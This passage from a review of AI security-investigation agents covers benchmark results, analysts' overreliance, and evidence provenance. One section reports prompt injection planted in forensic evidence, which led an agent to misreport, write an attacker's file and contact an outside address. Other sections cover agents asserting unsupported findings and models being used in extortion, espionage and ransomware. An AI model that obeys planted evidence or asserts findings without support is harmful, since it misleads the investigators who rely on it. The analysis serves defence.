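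The simulator also adds harmless events that resemble attacks: late-night sessions, sign-ins while travelling, bulk file operations and clusters of failed sign-ins. A travelling employee may sign in from an unfamiliar country, device and address at once. To recognise this as innocent, an agent has to consider what that employee normally does.

A security expert wrote 74 attack scenarios for the simulator. Four are brief, 44 last hours, and 26 last several days. Each investigation begins with a genuine alert about the attack. In the published example, the alert names an employee who received a suspicious email and gives the exact time. LEGION therefore tests how well an agent can follow one reliable clue through a simulated company's noisy data, but it is a poor guide to what the agent would do without one.

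The agent has a set of simulated security tools. Besides searching the logs, these can list risky users, pick out suspicious processes and check addresses against threat intelligence. Amouyal and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to compare five ways of organising the agent, with a limit of 20 model calls:

- Direct: the agent alternates freely between reasoning and using tools.
- ReAct: it has to write a thought before each action.
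- See–Plan–Act: it makes a plan, carries it out and can ask to revise it.
- Reflexion: a critic reviews the first report, and the agent investigates the gaps.
- Multi-agent: a coordinator assigns work to specialists in areas such as email and cloud systems.

All five did fairly well at finding evidence. Their tools returned 89% to 97% of the attack events, and their reports included 91% to 96% of the conclusions that the expert expected. For indicators (addresses, domains, web links and email addresses), recall was 82% to 88%, but precision was only 61% to 72%, so roughly three or four of every ten reported indicators did not belong to the attack.

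The agents found more of the evidence than a fixed playbook, which ran a set sequence of lookups and then had a model write the report. But none of the more elaborate designs solved the problem of false indicators. With GPT-5.5 at the healthcare firm, the Direct agent had an indicator precision of 64% and recall of 87%, while ReAct had 69% and 88%.

Some of the false indicators may result from the scoring. Amouyal and colleagues look for indicators by matching text in the report, which may not distinguish something the agent calls malicious from something it only mentions. Precision also falls when there are few real indicators, because the same number of false ones makes up a larger share of the indicators reported. This could help explain why precision was lowest on the four shortest attacks, at 56% to 59%, even though the agents found almost all of the events in those attacks.

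### Does more noise make the search harder?

Amouyal and colleagues retested the ReAct agent after tripling the rate of deceptive harmless events, and then after tripling the volume of all employee activity.

| Condition | Events found | Indicator recall | Indicator precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard simulation | 91% | 88% | 69% |
| Three times the deceptive events | 90% | 87% | 67% |
| Three times the activity | 89% | 86% | 65% |

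They conclude that extra noise doesn't significantly affect performance. This is plausible for an investigation that begins with the right person and time, because the agent can filter out most of the company in its first query. GPT-4o's reward on ExCyTIn-Bench also fell only slightly when the log grew to 44 days, probably for the same reason. The simulator also limits each kind of deceptive event to three per employee in a given period, so much of the added noise may concern people the agent never looks at. A hunting agent would have to compare all the employees, so the same noise could hinder it much more.

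Removing tools had a somewhat larger effect. The ReAct agent found 88% of the events without the detection tools and with threat intelligence reduced to a verdict of malicious or benign. It found 84% with only SQL and threat intelligence. Its indicator precision stayed around 70%. The high scores therefore don't depend mainly on the detection tools, although the agent had threat intelligence in every test.

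Amouyal and colleagues also ran four other models at the healthcare firm, once per scenario. The table compares the Direct agent with the multi-agent team. (The text of the paper names See–Plan–Act instead of the team, so one of the two labels must be wrong.)

| Model | Direct: recall | Direct: precision | Team: recall | Team: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79% | 75% | 100% | 67% |
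| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 52% | 99% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 71% | 94% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 56% | 99% | 40% |

If the table's labels are right, the team reported nearly every real indicator, but with three of the four models it also reported a larger share of false ones. That would make sense if the coordinator simply combined the specialists' lists. With Gemini, the team was more selective, but its reports included only 37% of the expected conclusions. LEGION appeared in November 2026 but has no results for GPT-6 Astra, which led on APTInvestBench.

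The agents also handled some attacks badly, which the averages don't show. In one, a fraudster sends ordinary-looking emails over several weeks to divert invoice payments, and different agents retrieved between 37% and 76% of the events. In another, an employee who has resigned downloads large numbers of files, and agents retrieved between 50% and 66%. Searching for a malicious address or program is little use in this second case, because the employee has a valid account and permission to open the files. Comparing the downloads with the employee's usual ones could expose the theft, but Amouyal and colleagues found that agents did not reliably do this.

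## 2026: telling attacks from ordinary activity

Because attacks are rare, a tool that finds every one can still be useless if it also flags a lot of ordinary activity.

Suppose the haulage firm's SIEM raises 1,000 alerts in a month and one of them comes from an attack. A tool that always catches the attack but wrongly accuses 5% of the harmless alerts will report about 51 alerts, 50 of them false. In general,

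precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of alerts that come from attacks, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. When attacks are rare, precision depends mostly on how *f* compares with *p*. The firm's tool already has perfect recall, so it can improve only by making fewer false accusations. For half of its reports to be right, *f* would have to fall to about 0.1%.

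According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, analysts at large organisations process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible fraction are confirmed as break-ins.

### Reading logs in chunks

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, published in June 2026 by Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues at the University of Chicago, Berkeley and Google, presents AuditBench, a test of how well models separate attacks from ordinary activity in audit logs. In these logs, an operating system records the files each program reads or writes, the programs it starts and the connections it makes.

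AuditBench has 51 scenarios. The researchers recorded 25 on their own virtual machines (the lab scenarios) and took 26 from OpTC, a public dataset from the US defence research agency DARPA. Fifteen scenarios contain only harmless activity, and five of those cover activity around false alarms from Velox, a recent attack detector. The models' four tasks were triage, finding persistence mechanisms, finding lateral movement and finding data theft.

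In AuditBench, software cuts each log into chunks of up to about 128,000 tokens, gives the model one chunk at a time and pools the answers. This tests how well a model reads the evidence it is given, whereas the agents in the hunting tests also had to find the evidence.

All five models caught all five attacks in the OpTC triage task, but they differed enormously in false alarms.

| Model | Attacks caught | False alarms in 145 harmless chunks | Precision |
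|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 | 29% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 | 4% |

Five of GPT-5's 17 accusations were right, a precision of 29%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision was 4% (5/121). Even GPT-5's precision would be much lower at realistic attack rates.

The scoring also favours models that flag many chunks. A model gets credit for an attack if it flags any chunk of that scenario, even one that doesn't contain the attack. The five attack scenarios fill 26 chunks. A program that flagged 80% of chunks at random would catch all five attacks about 99% of the time, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect recall is almost no evidence of its ability. At GPT-5's rate of 8%, random flagging would catch all five only about once in 200 attempts, so GPT-5 was evidently doing better than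 chance.

### The same false alarms, at 80% or 0.2%

Gemini 2.5 Pro raised 116 false alarms, equal to 80% of the harmless chunks. Those chunks contain 56,399 log lines, so the rate is 0.2% when measured per line, but an analyst would still have 116 false alarms to check.

AuditBench counts individual lines in its other three tasks, which makes their false positive rates look tiny. On the OpTC persistence task, Gemini 2.5 Pro found all four persistence mechanisms but also reported 34 false ones. Its false positive rate was only 0.05%, yet only about one in ten of its reports was correct. GPT-5 found three of the four mechanisms and reported three false ones, so half of its reports were correct.

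Chunk size also affects the false-alarm rate, which can rise even when the number of alarms falls. On the harmless lab scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 26 of 39 chunks (67%) when each had up to 200 lines, and all seven chunks (100%) when each had up to 1,600.

False alarms per hour of logs would be a more useful measure. The ten harmless OpTC recordings last 400 seconds in total, so GPT-5 raised a false alarm for every 33 seconds of one machine's activity, on average. At that rate, nobody could use it to watch machines continuously. A security team would probably have the model read only the logs around an alert, which would reduce the total number of false alarms.

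### Compact logs and small models

Anand and colleagues also converted each log into a graph of programs, files and connections, and wrote each edge as one line, such as a spreadsheet program starting a script. This shortened one recording from 1.2 million lines to 5,198. They could compare the graphs with the raw logs only on Linux scenarios, because the raw Windows logs were too long.

Neither compact nor raw logs were better for every model. Llama 4 Maverick had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with compact logs on all four tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least as well with raw logs on all four. On persistence, Gemini found all five mechanisms in the raw logs with no false alarms, but only four in the compact logs, with eight false alarms. The samples are very small, and the lateral movement comparison is based on a single attack.

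Small models sometimes matched or beat large ones. With compact logs, the best small model beat the best large one on three of the four lab tasks, but with raw logs the large models led on three. The researchers compared the best of three small models with the best of two large ones, which gives the small models a slight advantage. A team would also have to choose its model before knowing which would do best. GPT-5 mini tied with GPT-5 on OpTC triage but missed three of the five lab attacks, all of which GPT-5 caught. Llama 4 Maverick had a perfect score on lab triage but found only one of five data thefts. These models all date from 2025, so newer ones may compare differently.

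### Names that sound guilty

Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models raised, to see what triggered them. In 18 cases, the models relied heavily on suspicious names, such as a scheduled task called `clear_logs` and scripts called `invis.vbs` and `login_keys_64bit.bat`. In 17 cases, they also cited the order of events, such as one program starting another.

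A suspicious name is a reasonable lead but weak evidence, because administrators name scripts after what the scripts do and an intruder can choose an ordinary name. Four of the 19 were not clearly mistakes. They involved activity that a security team might well want to look into, such as turning off integrity checks, although DARPA had labelled it harmless.

Most false alarms came from only one or two models, so requiring several models to agree might remove many of them. The researchers suggest this but did not measure how many real attacks the requirement would also discard.

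The models explained real attacks fairly accurately. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded their explanations against the true record from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.8 for triage, 4.2 for data theft, 4.4 for persistence and 4.6 for lateral movement. On a sample of 30, 93% of its grades were within a point of the human consensus. The two Gemini models had the lowest triage scores, about 3.3 and 3.4, possibly because some of the chunks they flagged didn't contain the attack. These grades cover only explanations of real attacks, and an analyst reading a fluent explanation doesn't yet know whether the attack is real.

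### A nearly perfect score

Results are much more favourable in the triage part of SIABench. Jajodia and colleagues built 135 cases, each pairing an alert from Snort or Suricata, two widely used network intrusion detectors, with a segment of about 10,000 packets to check the alert against.

| Model | Real attacks recognised (of 55) | Harmless alerts wrongly accused (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 0 |
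| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 34 |

GPT-5 classified none of the 80 harmless alerts as attacks, but 80 is too few to show that its false positive rate is very low. The true rate could be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the haulage firm would get 37 false alarms a month for its one real attack.

The cases may also be easier than real alerts. Jajodia and colleagues separated harmless traffic from attack traffic before cutting it into segments, so the agent rarely has to pick an attack out of mixed traffic. Many of the attacks, such as floods of traffic and password guessing, are obviously repetitive. Both source datasets are public, and one dates from 2017, so the models may have learned the attackers' addresses during training.

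### Investigating before closing an alert

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, from October 2026, introduced ALERT-BENCH, in which the agent receives an alert and no other evidence. The researchers built it by replaying four days of recorded logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The agent can search for related alerts and events, count them and look for unusual patterns. It then either dismisses the alert or escalates it to an analyst. The test has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 come from attacks.

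The researchers compared five ways of organising an agent, all using the older model GPT-4.1. The simplest, which made up to three tool calls and then decided, did best. It escalated 134 of the 225 attack alerts and, judging from its published scores, raised one false alarm. The others were a ReAct agent, a majority vote among three investigations, and two designs that reviewed their own conclusions. The worst of the five missed 70% of the attack alerts.

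These agents too often dismissed attacks as ordinary activity, while most of the AuditBench models raised too many false alarms. The tests used different models and evidence, so it isn't clear which difference contributed most to the opposite results.

One attack can trigger many alerts, so an agent can miss 40% of attack alerts and still catch the attacks behind them. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from a search for hidden directories on a web server and 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, the website software. The simplest agent escalated 86 of the directory-search alerts and 47 of the WordPress alerts, so an analyst would have learned of both attacks.

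The records of the agents' searches show three recurring failures:

- They treated empty searches as reassurance. The ReAct agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but 30.3% when at least one returned records.
- Reviewing their own work made them worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions and reversed 79 right ones, while the other corrected 25 and reversed 132.
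- They closed alerts on thin evidence. The ReAct agent averaged 1.24 successful searches before escalating an alert but only 0.92 before dismissing one, although nobody may look at a dismissed alert again.

The first pattern doesn't prove that empty results caused the dismissals, because attacks that leave few other records may be harder to recognise. But for harmless alerts, an empty search changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

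### A second opinion from a separate agent

The proposed remedy, AIDA, divides the work among several agents. The Strategist decides what to search for, then gives a verdict and the evidence for it. The Adversary receives both, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for mistakes. The Judge then decides or asks for another round, and it needs stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to escalate it.

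With the same model and alerts, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. Its F1 score was 0.958, compared with 0.744 for the simplest agent, but it cost about 11 cents per alert instead of two. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated.

However, the mix of alerts makes this gain look more general than it is. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would score 0.989, higher than AIDA, without reading any logs. That filter would be useless at a company where ordinary visitors also cause such errors. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from the two web scans but only one of the five other attack alerts. It missed all three from a scan of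 network services and one of the two in which the intruder gained greater privileges.

Much of the improvement may also come from better instructions. AIDA's prompt warns the Strategist that a scan may leave no evidence beyond the alert itself, and that a search that finds nothing doesn't mean the alert is harmless. On 300 of the alerts, the Strategist alone scored 0.917 and the full system scored 0.952, a difference that could be due to chance. The full system used more than five times as many tokens.

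A second recording gives better evidence that AIDA works on other attacks. It includes password cracking, remote commands and data theft. Of its 337 alerts, 20 come from attacks, and AIDA caught 19 of those with unchanged prompts while raising two false alarms.

If the error rates from the main test held at the haulage firm, AIDA would escalate about 13 of the month's 1,000 alerts, and 12 of them would be false. That is a precision of 8%, but reviewing 13 alerts is far easier than reviewing 1,000. Low precision can be acceptable in triage if the number of escalated alerts is manageable and the agent rarely dismisses a real attack.

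### When analysts see the verdict

Having a person check a model's work helps only if that person notices the model's mistakes. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this with 167 professional analysts. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. Each analyst classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with likely threats at the top of the queue. A control group of 52 had a randomly ordered queue and no help from AI. A third group of 59 had the prioritised queue but saw no verdicts.

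The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted errors. Each queue included one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict and one malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict. For the second, Bono borrowed an explanation that would suit a genuine email of the same kind. The analysts who saw verdicts also learned that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" ones were correct.

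| Email | Analysts' error | With verdicts | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent wrong | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | Accused a harmless email | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent right | Missed the attack | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, agent right | Accused a harmless email | 14% | 35% |

When the agent wrongly called an attack safe, analysts were almost three times as likely to miss it. Its false alarms had no clear effect, perhaps because analysts looked harder at emails the agent called malicious. Relying on the agent also had benefits, since analysts' false alarms fell from 35% to 14% when it correctly called an email safe.

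The group given the agent's verdicts saw the planted attack in the later part of the queue, after the emails the agent had called malicious, while the control group could see it at any point. The order could therefore explain some of the extra misses. The third group could help settle this, but Bono leaves it out of the comparison of errors.

Bono concludes that analysts gain little by checking the emails that the agent dismisses, and that the agent should close them automatically. This saves time when the agent is accurate. Analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when the agent made no errors, and about three times as many when a fifth of emails were malicious and the agent's precision and recall were 80%.

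But the analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly dismissed, and automatic closure would miss all of them. By these figures, if the agent recognised 80 of 100 malicious emails, analysts who reviewed only those 80 would catch about 70. If they reviewed everything, they would catch about 81, roughly what the control group achieved without the agent. Bono found no statistically significant loss of recall from automatic closure, but the trial was too small to rule one out.

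A second randomised study examined longer investigations. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025), 148 participants each investigated two alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. Some used ordinary tools and others used an AI investigator from Dropzone AI. Dropzone AI reports that its users were 22–29% more accurate and 45–61% faster. Both alerts required people to confirm a malicious finding, so the study provides little evidence about false reassurance.

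Practitioners already worry about this problem. Those surveyed in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked overreliance above invented facts as a concern.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes seven tickets on which analysts in a working security operations centre overruled an AI assistant. In all seven, the assistant labelled the activity malicious and the analyst labelled it benign. The assistant was clearly wrong in only one, where it mistook a malware sample mentioned in an alert's reference links for something found on the computer. These disagreements can't show how often analysts accepted the assistant's wrong dismissal of an attack, because both verdicts would then have been benign.

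*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated letting a model's verdicts on 73 attack cases take effect without human review. When a human reviewed every alert, the team contained 32 of the attacks, with a median delay of 28.7 minutes. In the automatic version, a confident "malicious" verdict isolated the machine or account at once, and a "benign" verdict closed the alert. The median delay fell to 8.9 minutes and human reviews fell from 76 a day to six, but the system contained only 17 attacks. It also took 16 actions a day, of which two were mistakes that affected harmless activity, such as isolating an engineer during an incident. Raising the required confidence from 80% to 95% reduced these mistakes only to 1.3 a day.

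## 2026: whether a finding rests on the evidence

In the 16-step run on ExCyTIn-Bench, GPT-4o named the right account without looking at a record of the inbox rule. That counts as a success on a test, but a company might suspend an employee because of such a finding in a real case, so a second person has to be able to check it, starting from the record it came from.

Investigators had rules about this long before language models. In the *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence*, Williams (2012) tells UK police to keep an audit trail of everything they do to digital evidence, so that an independent third party could repeat the work and "achieve the same result". In guidance for NIST, the US standards institute, Nelson and colleagues similarly say that company security teams should preserve the integrity and origin of the data they collect and of the record of their own actions. Most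 malware incidents never lead to a prosecution, but the data still counts as evidence.

Agents make it harder to verify a finding, because a second run on the same logs may find evidence for different parts of the attack, as happened on APTInvestBench. A third party can still repeat each query, so a finding needs to come with the query, the record it returned, and whatever connects that record to the conclusion.

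### Right answers that nobody could check

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the connection between a finding and its evidence is easy to lose. The study used logs of AI agents instead of logs of a break-in. The agents had carried out tasks at a simulated bank and had been told to list the inputs behind each action by identifiers such as "in-3". Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then investigated 64 of these cases.

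In one case, an agent opened a bill that contained an account number, then sent money to that account and cited in-3. This identifier referred to an earlier record containing the account number, and the investigator had to work out which one. The log shows that the number was in the bill, but not what in-3 refers to. A separate key lists the record behind each identifier. Yun and colleagues supplied the key in some runs and withheld it in others.

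Let *H* be the set of earlier records that contain the account number, *B* the set of identifiers that the agent cited, and *m*(*b*) the record that identifier *b* refers to. The correct answer is

*J* = *H* ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *B*}

that is, the records that both contain the number and appear among the agent's citations. Without the key, the investigator knows *H* and *B* but not *m*. In 36 of the 64 cases this doesn't matter, for example because the agent cited nothing. In the other 28, the investigator can't establish the answer without the key.

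Yun and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

- Agreement with the full reference: the answer matches the complete log, including any parts that the investigator didn't have.
- Supported finding: the investigator gives a definite answer, and the records supplied establish it.
- Justified abstention: the investigator declines to answer, and the records supplied do leave the question open.
- Unsupported assertion: the investigator gives a definite answer that the records supplied don't establish.

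An unsupported assertion can still agree with the full reference. For the bill, the possibilities are:

| Answer | Key supplied? | Agrees with full reference? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill | No | Yes | Unsupported assertion |
| Cannot tell | No | No | Justified abstention |
| The bill | Yes | Yes | Supported finding |
| Cannot tell | Yes | No | Unjustified abstention |

Sonnet answered "the bill" both times. On a test that compares answers only with the full reference, Sonnet would get full marks for both, while an investigator that correctly said it could not tell would lose marks.

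The next table shows the results for the 28 cases that required the key.

| Investigator | Key supplied? | Supported findings | Justified abstentions | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Sonnet's guesses were good partly because the agent had cited a record containing the value in 24 of the 28 cases. An investigator who always assumed this would have been right in those cases, but would have created a false link in the other four, where the agent had cited something else.

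Conventional scoring would have shown little effect from the missing key. Across all 64 cases, the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full reference rose only from 46 to 49 when it received the key. The number that were right given the records supplied, counting justified abstentions, rose from 26 to 49.

Asking a second model wouldn't have solved the problem either. In 11 cases without the key, both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer. Their agreement made the answer look better supported without adding any evidence.

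Sonnet and Luna each got 15 of the 64 cases wrong, even with the key. A simple program that matched text and looked up identifiers got all 64 right with the key. It also got all 64 right without the key, by abstaining in the 28 cases that needed it. This is expected, since the questions required only matching and lookup, but it is a good reason to leave such checks to ordinary software.

The study is small, with cases from 13 tasks at one simulated bank. Both models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and newer models might abstain more often. The researchers removed the key themselves, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack one, but similar gaps occur in security logs. In the APTInvestBench attack with the file `error2.aspx`, an agent that blamed the web server software without finding the record that identifies it would be correct but would lack supporting evidence.

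*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey published in June, found no benchmark that evaluated the complete chain from evidence to answer.

### Evidence that the intruder wrote

Intruders write some of the text that an agent reads in an investigation, such as file names, account names, and the emails and web requests that end up in logs. The agent receives this text in the same context as its instructions and may mistake it for one of them. Planting text to exploit this is called prompt injection.

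Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, demonstrated three such attacks on an agent that was examining disk images for a human examiner. The agent used Gemma 4 12B, a small model running on the examiner's own computer, and read the disks through Autopsy, a forensic program. The attacks had different results:

- The agent reported that a disk contained no photographs of rhinoceroses, although it contained two.
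- The agent wrote a file with content chosen by the attacker to the examiner's computer.
- The agent contacted an outside address, which could have alerted the suspect that an examination was under way.

The agent's permissions determined how much harm each attack could do. The attack that produced the wrong label needed only Autopsy's own tools for the agent, which are read-only. The other two attacks worked only because the examiner had also given the agent a tool for writing files or using the network, as an examiner might do so that the agent can save notes or look up documentation. Restricting permissions therefore protects the examiner's computer, but an agent that can only read may still reach a false conclusion.

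Each demonstration was run only once, so the results show that the attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. In wider trials, agents often did not open the planted text, and larger models complied less often. Breitinger and colleagues did not test the large commercial models.

### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | Tested? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to evidence | Yes, under attack | The agent needs somewhere else to save its notes |
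| No network access | No, but it blocks outbound signals by design | The agent can't look things up online |
| Telling the model that evidence is not instructions | Yes, with partial success | Very little |
| Fixed rules on which alerts a model may close | Yes, in simulation | More false alarms |
| Citations that software can check | Yes, on small samples | Extra record-keeping |
| Human review of the underlying data | Not in these studies | Analysts' time |

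The largest test of read-only access was a competition for investigating agents, run by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. According to *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026), 90 incident responders judged 123 agents and tried to make them alter the systems under investigation. Almost all the agents blocked these attempts through restrictions in their code rather than instructions to the model. One finalist refused all 14 destructive actions it faced.

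The competition also required agents to trace every finding to a specific file, log entry or other artefact. SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone* describes winning agents whose software records a finding only if it leads to a real artefact. SANS Institute considers fabrication "effectively ruled out" as a result. That is too strong, because an agent can still misread a real record. A traceable report can also be incomplete. When one judge ran the winning agent on a test disk, it found 119 of 143 artefacts, or 83%.

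Instructions to the model are easy to add but are a much weaker defence. In tests on the older GPT-4o-mini, *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) found that text-level defences cut the average success rate of planted text from 26.6% to 11.8%. In the third demonstration by Breitinger and colleagues, the model considered that it might be facing an attack but complied anyway. Warning the model about planted instructions also doesn't protect against a planted false statement, which the model may believe.

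A better defence against false statements is to let the agent check them against other evidence. In the rhinoceros case, the agent could read text but not view the pictures. Breitinger and colleagues gave two models a tool for viewing them, and one model then detected the contradiction. They did not test their other proposed safeguards.

### Limiting what the model may decide

Another approach is to assume the model will sometimes be wrong and restrict the decisions it can make. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested such a rule in its simulated company. A model could close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and other software had scored the risk below 0.9. Without the rule, a small Gemini model closed every alert for 17 of 39 detected attacks. With the rule, that number fell to 11, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

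The rule depends partly on the model's confidence score, which may be uninformative. Small models fine-tuned for the same study always output 0.9 because their training examples did, so the confidence requirement excluded nothing.

A fuller version combined better detection with a rule that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached an analyst whatever the model decided. The other 25 depended on the model, Gemini 4, and it passed all of them on. Text planted to hide seven of these attacks also failed, because each attack had raised another alert that the attacker could not influence. In three further simulations, however, the model failed to pass on four attacks.

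### Citations, gaps and human review

Software can check some citations. *Holmes* (2026), an agent that investigates denial-of-service attacks, must quote the supplied evidence word for word for each key item, so a text search can expose an invented quotation. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) instead gives each artefact a unique identifier that stays with it through every stage of processing. All the artefacts retained their original details, and the system merged 24 of 26 records correctly. Investigators can use the identifiers to trace a wrong merge back to the original records.

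But a model can cite real evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, every model cited only events that were in its evidence, yet models without the rule lost 31% to 44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected.

Missing evidence also needs to be recorded. AIDA, the triage system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, keeps a ledger in which its agents can add entries but not change existing ones. The ledger distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run. AIDA made an average of 4.79 tool calls before dismissing an alert, which ends the investigation, and 2.27 before escalating one.

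Even so, AIDA cannot end with a justified abstention, because its Judge must escalate or dismiss the alert by the third round. AIDA missed one attack in the second recording. The Strategist searched too narrowly and retrieved only the original alert, and the Adversary and the Judge accepted that incomplete evidence. The researchers have not tested whether the ledger helps analysts notice such gaps.

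The remaining check is human review. SANS Institute leaves validation, interpretation and reporting to the investigator in Protocol SIFT, the agent that competition entrants had to extend. Breitinger and colleagues warn that review offers little protection if the examiner reads only the agent's answer. In the rhinoceros case, an examiner who opened the photographs would have seen the mistake at once.

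Reviewing everything would take away much of the benefit of using an agent. In one run, the competition's winner made 773 tool calls across 120 gigabytes of evidence. Software could confirm that each cited record exists and that the identifiers match, leaving analysts to judge whether the records support the conclusion. When the agent proposes dismissing an alert, analysts would also need to see where it searched, since it may never have retrieved the record that matters.

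## 2025 to 2026: the same skills in the hands of defenders and intruders

An investigator might search the haulage firm's sign-in log for every computer that Ortega's account has used, to see how far the attack spread. An intruder with Ortega's password could run the same query and use the same results to see where else the password might work.

Much of what the tests measure is useful to both sides in this way.

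| Skill | Use to an investigator | Use to an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Working out an unfamiliar schema | Finding the log that recorded the attack | Finding the table of customer records |
| Linking accounts to machines | Tracing how the attack spread | Seeing which machines a stolen password opens |
| Picking out the records that matter | Separating evidence from routine activity | Separating valuable data from the rest |

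Other skills matter mostly to one side. An intruder has to get in and avoid detection, and a high score on ExCyTIn-Bench is no evidence that a model can do either, because the test gives the agent access to the database. An investigator has to rule out innocent explanations and find every persistence mechanism, whereas an intruder who wants data to sell can stop at the first valuable table.

### Sorting stolen data

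Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described several intruders who used its models to search through other people's data. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) covers an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the break-ins and afterwards. It sorted stolen personal, medical and financial records and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much ransom to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

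The same report describes a criminal who used Claude purely to analyze logs from malware that steals passwords and browsing data. Claude helped to classify the websites each victim visited, rank them by number of visits and build a profile of the victim. This is ordinary log analysis, and an investigator might do much the same to find out what the malware had exposed.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. In one example, Claude received stolen credentials for a database, worked out its structure, identified the most powerful accounts, sorted the data by its value to the operators and wrote a summary. This took two to six hours, including 5 to 20 minutes for a human operator to review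 the findings and approve what to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the campaign's tactical work. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also made the kinds of mistakes seen in the defensive tests. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

These are individual cases, and Anthropic chose them because they were unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 56% had used Claude to collect data from compromised systems, but only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. Most sought help with preparations such as writing malware. Between the first and second halves of the year, tool development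 became 12% less common and account discovery 8.9% more common. That may be the start of a shift towards work inside victims' networks, though the changes are small. The accounts are also not a random sample, since they include only those that Anthropic caught and had enough detail to classify.

More recent cases show the same pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports that criminals who get into a network typically go straight to the databases and often rely on the AI to understand each one. One group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. An odd or badly documented database used to slow intruders down, but it probably offers less protection now.

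### The JadePuffer ransomware

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig believes is the first documented ransomware attack that a language model carried out from start to finish. The attacker, which Sysdig named JadePuffer, entered through a neglected internet-facing server. It searched that server for passwords and keys, then attacked a separate production database. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and several whole databases, and left a ransom note.

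Sysdig recorded more than 600 short programs that the attacker sent. Many contained plain-English comments explaining the program's purpose and why the attacker had picked a particular target. People rarely write such comments in throwaway code, but language models often do. The attacker also corrected its mistakes quickly. Within 31 seconds of one failed login, it sent a 15-line program that fixed the cause.

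This is good evidence that a model did the hands-on work, but weaker evidence that nobody directed it. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions and does not know where the password for the production database came from, so a person may have supplied both the password and the target. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) reports that Aaron Walton, of the security company Expel, thinks an unskilled human operator was still directing the model.

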